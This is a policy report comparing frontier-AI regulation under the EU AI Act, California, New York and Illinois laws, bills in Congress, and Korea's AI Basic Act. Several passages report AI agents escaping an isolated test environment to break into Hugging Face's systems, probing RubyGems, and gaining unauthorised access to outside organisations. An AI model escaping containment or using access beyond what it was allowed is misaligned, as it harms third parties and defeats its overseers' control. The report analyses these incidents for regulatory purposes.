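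The Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how much access it can demand. An ordinary interface may be enough, but the Commission can also ask for access to the source code, the weights, and the computers that host the model, along with every kind of access the company gives its own employees. It can have the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

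Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with the Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it, though withdrawal does little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases.

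A fine under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros, so a start-up with sales of 50 million euros could be fined up to 30 per cent of its sales. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on models, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a required measure, so it does not have to complete every earlier step first.

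Companies have procedural protections. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, though each new step in its investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years.

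The usual enforcement process could take too long if a model is already causing harm, so in urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### Who can prompt an investigation

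The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels that the AI Office opened when enforcement began. The general complaint tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A patient could use it to complain about ChatGPT, but would complain to a national authority if the clinic's triage assistant had misled them. That authority could then ask the Commission to look at the assistant's underlying model. The Future of Life Institute thinks people may also be able to complain to national authorities about a model itself, but the Act's wording leaves this uncertain.

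The second channel is for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. They may be the only people who can tell the AI Office about a failed safety test or an incident with an unreleased model.

Downstream providers have the third channel, a legal right to complain about a model provider. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let them give their views before it decides to close the case without a fine. The triage firm is well placed to notice that a model behaves differently from its documentation, but if it complains, it could lose access to the model its business runs on. The AI Office promises confidentiality, but this helps less if only one customer could have noticed the fault.

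The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. A simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The other channels have no such deadline, so an alert from the panel is probably the surest way to get a quick decision.

### How the Hugging Face incident reached the Commission

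The first serious test came shortly before the Commission could enforce the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they escaped from an isolated environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the models were its own.

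Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office. But according to 高, Brando Benifei, one of the members who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Both accounts could be partly right. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The quotation is weakly sourced, but if it is accurate, Benifei's complaint is true of Parliament and the public but not of the Commission. The reporting duty would also have worked as intended, because the Act requires a company to inform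 the AI Office but does not require it to publish anything.

Benifei still had reason to worry. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion but not identify the model, so the Commission depended on OpenAI for that fact, which was the most important one. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, had made a similar point before enforcement began, saying that nearly everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it.

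### The incidents that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI's notification looks less reassuring given two other incidents. In September, independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI had also not reported that its agents had turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum.

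These omissions may not have broken the law, because it is unclear what counts as "serious". Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the definition refers to AI systems, not models. A break-in that an engineer stops in time may have no such result, although it could reveal more about a model's dangers than many accidents do. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company can argue that an unsuccessful attack was not serious.

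Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of reportable incidents, including some near misses. Companies would then send more reports, some of them trivial. That seems worthwhile in the early years, because a regulator that receives reports only of disasters cannot learn which warning signs matter.

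### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

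Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests for information, but did not name them. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some for months. The Commission asked the companies it wrote to how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too.

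On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as an investigation into both companies. Anthropic's case concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

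It is unclear whether these are the August requests or later ones. The subjects are much the same, though by October Virkkunen had also mentioned whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. A request for information is the mildest of the Commission's formal powers, and reports up to early December 2026 mention no fine or compulsory access to a model.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

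OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission has no power over what happened. Constantin cites lawyers who say the AI Act does not cover the companies' tests because it exempts research done before a model reaches the market.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in, than for the other model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties under Article 55 to secure it and reduce its risks. Those duties also cover risks from a model's development. It would be odd if a company could suspend them by calling a particular use of the model a test.

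The exemption is a much better defence for the more capable model involved, which had not been released. The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but OpenAI could reply that it never intended the model to leave its isolated environment. If that reply succeeds, the Act will be weakest when a company knows least about what its new model can do. The Commission might still win on its broader reading of when a model is on the market, which includes some internal uses.

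### Can the AI Office do the job?

Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Many of the AI Office's 140 staff do other work. If the safety unit is the right comparison, the EU has about a quarter of the recommended number. The AI Omnibus has meanwhile given the AI Office more products to supervise.

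Forty people can read model reports and ask good questions, but they could hardly run full evaluations of several leading models at once. The Commission can appoint outside experts, though few are qualified. When choosing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but people learn to test leading models partly by working with the companies that make them, so the experts with the fewest ties to those companies could also have the least experience.

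A small staff can still act early. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act. It imposed no fines in the first year, but platforms began to take the law more seriously. But the team enforcing that law was larger and had years of competition cases to learn from.

Critics also question the AI Office's independence, since it is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The Commission wants Europe to have a successful AI industry, and the AI Office has invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of innovation centres. Officials who promote an industry may be reluctant to penalise it, although the companies under most scrutiny so far are American. The scientific panel provides some independence. The Commission appoints the panel's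 members in a personal capacity for two years, and they publish declarations of interest. Samwald, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped to lead the drafting of the safety and security chapter, are now on the panel. They know the Code's requirements well, but may find it harder than an outsider would to conclude that the Code is inadequate.

The system's reliance on companies is a deeper problem than staffing or independence. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that leaving so much to providers' discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. Under the Code, a company defines its own risk tiers, runs or arranges the tests, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and judges whether an incident is serious enough to report. A company that wanted to release a model quickly could make the choice that favours release at each stage without writing anything false.

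Regulators have good reason to start from companies' own reports, because the companies know their models best and a regulator that tried to write every test itself would soon fall behind. The threat of a fine for misleading information also gives companies a reason to be accurate, but only if someone can discover the error. Outside researchers found the RubyGems incident because it left traces on a public website, but they would not be able to see a failed test inside a company.

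The Commission's power to examine a model directly is therefore useful even if it can carry out only a few evaluations. If it examined even one or two leading models a year, chosen without warning, and compared the results with the companies' reports, every provider would have to allow for its own model being next. Article 92 may not permit purely random checks, because the Commission must first find a company's information insufficient or have a systemic risk to investigate. After the summer of 2026, it would have little difficulty meeting either condition for OpenAI or Anthropic.

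## What have American states enacted, and what is before Congress?

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on companies that develop the most capable AI models. Under each law, a developer must publish its plan for preventing catastrophes, describe each new model when it releases it, and report serious incidents to the state. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect in January 2027. Congress has passed no equivalent, although some of the proposals before it are stricter than any of the state laws.

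### What the three laws require

The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have revenue above 500 million dollars and train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does next, how it protects the weights and how it uses outside testers. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

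A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, listing its languages, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its tests for catastrophic risks, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include all this in its model card instead of publishing a separate report.

A firm building a triage assistant could learn from the transparency report whether the developer rules out clinical use. The report would not have to disclose that the model often misses chest pain. The firm could ask the developer, which must give the public a way to contact it, but none of the three laws gives downstream providers a right to an answer.

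Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

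The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

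SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) differ more in detail than in design.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
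| Report due if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
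| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A developer that discovered an incident on the morning of 1 March would have to report it to New York and Illinois by the morning of 4 March and to California by 16 March. New York's office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, without another vote in the legislature. Large developers pay the running costs of the scheme in both New York and Illinois.

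The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The EU's rules allow fines of up to 3 per cent of revenue, which would be 600 million dollars for a company with revenue of 20 billion. The main penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to publish the shorter transparency report and report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so.

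### How SB 1047 became SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier, much stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes that SB 1047 placed duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors. It also required a "kill switch", meaning that developers had to be able to shut down a model and its copies completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the earlier bill required annual audits, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used for training.

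*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that industry fought the bill and that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts, who recommended more transparency and outside testing of models. Wiener's second bill followed their general approach, but legislators weakened it too before it passed. In July 2025 they added a duty to hire an outside auditor, then removed it from the final text. New York's legislators did much the same with the RAISE Act.

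An analysis by the California State Assembly lists other late changes to SB 53. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also made companies' assessments of risks from internal models confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the last of these changes. SB 53 protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and an employer accused of retaliation has to prove that it had another reason for its action. An engineer outside the safety team who came across a failed test would have to rely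 on California's general whistleblower law, and a company is least likely to have briefed such employees on what they may say.

CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while the more modest ones, which require roughly what companies already do, have become law. That is good evidence of what could pass between 2024 and mid-2026, but weak evidence of which rules work.

### The first year of SB 53

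The public learned little from official sources about how SB 53 worked in 2026. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the state every three months. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce anonymised summaries of the incidents it reviews until January 2027, when the attorney general's summaries of whistleblower reports also start.

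Published safety frameworks are weak evidence of SB 53's effect because, according to the law's preamble, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. Since January 2026, however, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) describes the law's record and mentions no such penalty.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reports. Nobody is known to have been hurt, which rules out the first and third of the law's four kinds of reportable incident, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, which rules out the second. The fourth kind comes closest, but it requires the model to deceive its developer, and a model can escape from an isolated environment without deceiving anyone.

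The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, is less certain than the state and says it is unclear whether companies had to report any of the past year's incidents, including this one. By then companies had disclosed dozens of cases in which they lost control of a model.

This is a serious problem for a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the dilemma behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by giving the state information on which to base later rules, but in 2026 the state could have learned about the most important incident from the news.

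The threshold also means that a developer would probably not have to tell California if thieves copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was physically hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to report the theft within five days.

### Should only catastrophes count?

Critics object that the laws don't cover most of the harm a model can do. Suppose a fault in one model caused triage assistants at many clinics to send heart patients home, and 60 of them died over a year. The deaths would not come from a single incident, and bad advice is not a weapon, a crime or an escape from control, so none of the three laws would require the developer to report the deaths or to test for the fault. A signatory to the EU's Code would have to report even one such death once it learned that its model was involved.

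Supporters reply that a narrow law can be clear and cheap to comply with, and that other laws can deal with other harms. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists separate state laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers. It also makes little sense to send reports of bad medical advice to an emergency agency. This reply is reasonable for the triage assistant, provided that someone regulates medical products, but weak for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved exactly the kind of behaviour the laws are about but did less damage than it might have.

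In December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk to a single death or serious injury. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model. That requirement probably would have covered the Hugging Face incident, which the lower threshold alone would not have covered. Wiener supports amending his own law. Legislators cannot take up the bill until they return in January.

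### Who checks what the companies write?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they work out good practice. Each company decides which abilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and what safeguards are enough. The law makes those decisions binding on the company, but it sets no minimum standard for them.

Holding developers to their own promises can reward vagueness. One developer might promise to give outside experts four weeks with every new model, while another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both allow three weeks, only the first has broken the law, although their models received the same scrutiny. A lawyer advising the first company would suggest a less specific promise next year. New York's law makes vague promises slightly harder because it requires a framework to describe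 the company's methods "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to find out whether a company keeps its promises, so the state has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

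Ziosi and colleagues defend letting companies write the first draft because they have much of the relevant expertise. Publishing the frameworks also lets researchers compare them and embarrass companies whose frameworks are weak. The laws forbid companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company cannot simply make up the safeguards it describes.

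But as the report's title suggests, the argument depends on somebody verifying what companies write. California's law relies on such verification but provides little of it, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluation.

### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, a requirement that California and New York had dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits begin a year later. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days to comply.

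The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the law that covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and false statements. The auditor must describe any material departures, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority. The law firm Cooley sees this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their risk management works.

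The text falls short of that ambition. The audit tests compliance, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. The audit also does not cover the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, where companies might have the strongest reasons not to comply fully. The auditor would still look at incidents indirectly, because the framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

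A compliance audit could still catch many broken commitments. Suppose a company commits in its framework to having a safety committee review every test before release. An auditor could ask for the minutes, compare their dates with the release date and find that the committee met a week too late. Under California's law, nobody outside the company could find this out unless an employee came forward.

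The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are reasonable for a document that describes how to steal a model's weights, but they could make a careful audit very slow if the company applied them to everything.

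Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company can still redact trade secrets and security matters, so the state may never read all of it. The company must explain the nature of each redaction and keep the full version for as long as it offers the model, plus five years.

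The law firm Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could guide regulators' investigations or become evidence in a lawsuit. These uses are much of the report's value to the public, but they also give companies a reason to redact heavily and to choose an auditor who writes cautiously.

### Are there enough auditors?

SB 315 requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hired a few specialists might therefore qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor, like a financial auditor, has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again next year.

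No official list yet shows how many organisations could do this work. Under a new law, AB 1405, California is setting up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity. Another new law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models and systems. Newsom has told state agencies to speed up both. The registry should eventually give a better idea of how many qualified organisations there are, although it will also include auditors of hiring software and other products that have little in common with a frontier model.

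Demand for auditors will be small at first, because only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, and a few good teams could audit them all. Finding people who are both expert and independent is harder. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but in a field this small an auditor may well be examining former colleagues or a future employer.

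Unlike the EU's Code, the Illinois law makes no exception for a company that cannot find a qualified auditor, so a company without an auditor risks a penalty. This gives developers a reason to help the auditing profession grow before 2028, but it could also lead them to accept whoever is available.

### California returns to ideas it rejected

The summer's incidents changed Newsom's position. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. Under the recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would set mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and use. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting a model down, and the state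 could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047's kill switch still seemed to have no political prospects in June 2026, when CSIS observed that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. Five months later Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, was recommending something similar, though he maintains that the veto was right at the time.

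Baseline standards would address the complaint that companies evaluate themselves, but state officials would have to write the standards and keep them up to date. An emergency power to shut down a model is easier to justify than to use, because it would not work on copies of an open-weight model, and officials might have only hours to weigh the danger against the damage to hospitals and businesses that depended on the model.

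The legislature still has to turn these recommendations into law. Newsom is in his final weeks in office, so his successor will sign or veto the resulting bills.

### Is there a patchwork of state rules?

Developers have long complained that they could face a different law in every state. Levi and colleagues see SB 315 as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws, and the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the RAISE Act as another unique state standard. Wiley's main example is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

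That example is less troubling than it sounds, because a company that meets the shorter deadline can send the same report to every state. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement of the three laws nearly identical. New York amended its law in March 2026 partly to bring it closer to California's. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which the states create a national standard in practice.

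For now, the extra burden on a company with more than $500 million in revenue seems modest. It has to register in two states on different schedules, pay two sets of fees and file with three agencies, but it can use the same framework and transparency report for all three. California and Illinois also prevent cities and counties from adding their own rules on these models.

The case for a single national rule could become much stronger than it is today. If California adopted its own baseline standards and Illinois kept its audit, a developer might have to satisfy two sets of experts with different views of what a safe model is. A shutdown ordered by one state could also affect users in the other 49, because a company may not be able to withdraw a model from only one state.

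### Attempts to override the states

Congress can replace state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 it considered putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, but dropped the moratorium. President Donald Trump's administration regards many state rules as obstacles to American leadership in AI. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also set out ways to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

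The administration's view of the risks shifted soon afterwards. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered requiring government review of such models before release. The order it issued in June instead invited companies to give the government early access voluntarily. A federal centre that evaluates AI models has signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

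A good argument for national rules is that a frontier model is the same product in every state, and that the federal government has expertise on weapons and cyberattacks that an emergency agency in Illinois cannot match. CSIS, however, treats the states as useful places to test rules and says their experience should inform a federal law.

The effect of a federal law copied from SB 53 would depend on whether states could still set stricter rules. If they could, Illinois could keep its audit and California could add standards. Otherwise, the audit and New York's 72-hour deadline would disappear, and the whole country would have a law that California's governor called insufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard for this reason, even though the group's criticisms would apply equally to a state with no law.

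All three states let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois can also accept a federal regime in place of its own, but only if that regime includes independent audit requirements at least as strict as the state's.

### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so none adopts the White House's March recommendation.

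The bills before Congress differ in how much they would require before anything goes wrong. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could evaluate a model and ban it, but the developer would have no national standard to design for and might not know what result would lead to a ban. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, which neither the EU nor any of the three states requires.

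Requiring approval would place the burden of proof on the company, and a regulator as short of evaluators as the EU's AI Office would become a bottleneck. A rule about release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not released the most capable model involved.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closer to addressing that problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would no longer depend entirely on what a company chose to tell them. The government could also limit how fast models' capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of these measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, some months after Illinois's first audits.

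A Senate bill from September 2026 is closer to the existing state laws. It would require developers to disclose information and leave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. Congress would find it easier to agree on disclosure than on approval or resident inspectors, but California's first year shows that the effectiveness of disclosure rules depends heavily on which incidents a company has to disclose.

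None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be introduced again.

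## How do Korea, China, Japan and Brazil treat general-purpose models?

South Korea and China have binding rules that can apply to providers of general-purpose models. Korea's rules depend on how much compute the provider used in training, and China's depend on whether the provider offers a service to the public. Japan's AI law has no penalties and relies on companies to cooperate. Brazil's Senate has approved a bill with duties for general-purpose systems, but the bill has stalled in the Chamber of Deputies.

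### Korea's extra duties for very large models

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, mainly regulates how AI is used. Its central category is "high-impact AI", which CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area, such as healthcare, energy, hiring or lending. Without Article 32, general-purpose models would fall outside most of the law, much as they do in Vietnam.

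That article covers AI systems trained with more compute than a threshold set by decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds the two conditions described earlier, on advanced technology and on broad, serious risks. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) translates the article as requiring a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety accidents. The company must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

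The ministry's non-binding guidelines explain what this involves and are the best indication of how officials will read the law. According to Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a developer must look for bias, security weaknesses and ways to misuse the model, partly by having testers attack it, and must update this work every quarter. Risk assessors must be independent of the teams that build and sell the model. The developer files its documents with the ministry within three months of determining that a model meets the criteria, and again within a month if a modification raises the risk or new risks are discovered.

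A developer must alert the ministry within 24 hours of learning of a safety incident. It must report on its initial response within seven days and on the resolution within 15. The guidelines' examples of incidents include harmful or illegal outputs, leaks of personal information and loss of control over a system, if they significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights, or public safety. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be more likely to qualify here than in California.

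Under Article 32, developers submit their results only to the ministry. They do not have to publish anything, and downstream providers have no right to the results, so a firm building a triage assistant on a covered model would receive no information under the article.

Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials described these safety obligations as a world first. That claim is doubtful because the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025 and California's since 1 January 2026. In *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, an article for the Korean news agency Newsis, 윤 (2026) compares Article 32 with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive that outsiders check a model's safety each time it reaches a new level of ability. Both add safety requirements as models become more powerful, but the Korean duty applies above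 a set amount of compute, and the developer can carry out the checks itself.

### What happens to a firm that builds on someone else's model

The Korean statute divides duties by role less clearly than the EU's does. It regulates "AI business operators", which are either developers or companies that use a developer's AI to provide products and services. The duties in Article 32 fall on the developer that trained the model, but they can pass to a company that substantially modifies it. Eichen's examples of substantial modification include retraining at least a third of the parameters, changing the architecture, and integrating the model with a high-impact system.

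The first of these tests resembles the EU's one-third rule but counts parameters instead of compute. A firm that briefly fine-tuned every parameter of a model would therefore exceed the Korean limit but normally stay far below the EU's. A firm that trained a small add-on without changing the original parameters might stay below both limits and still remove the model's safeguards. Korea partly addresses this by also counting fine-tuning that changes a system's risks.

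The same problem arises for high-impact products, whatever the size of the model. The guidelines treat a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a developer. If the triage assistant counted as high-impact, the small firm would have to document the training data, explain how the system works and build in ways for people to intervene, as well as meet a service provider's duties. It could do most of this for its own instructions and medical library, but not for the general-purpose model it uses.

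The decree lets a service provider rely on measures the developer has already taken, provided that the provider has not materially changed the system. This could save a clinic's supplier a lot of work if it resold a finished assistant. It seems to offer much less to the firm that built the assistant, because building it made the firm a developer. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026) reports advice from the lawyer Lee Geun-woo that companies bringing in outside AI should secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and supporting documents. This advice is sensible but hard for a small firm to follow.

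The triage firm may avoid the high-impact duties. Park describes how the ministry used guidelines to narrow the high-impact category. In healthcare, the category now covers services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene, and medical devices in the highest of four risk classes. The decree also exempts digital medical products from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws specific to them. A triage assistant would probably fall outside the category if a nurse checks its advice, but might fall inside it if it replies to patients unsupervised, unless medical product law already applies.

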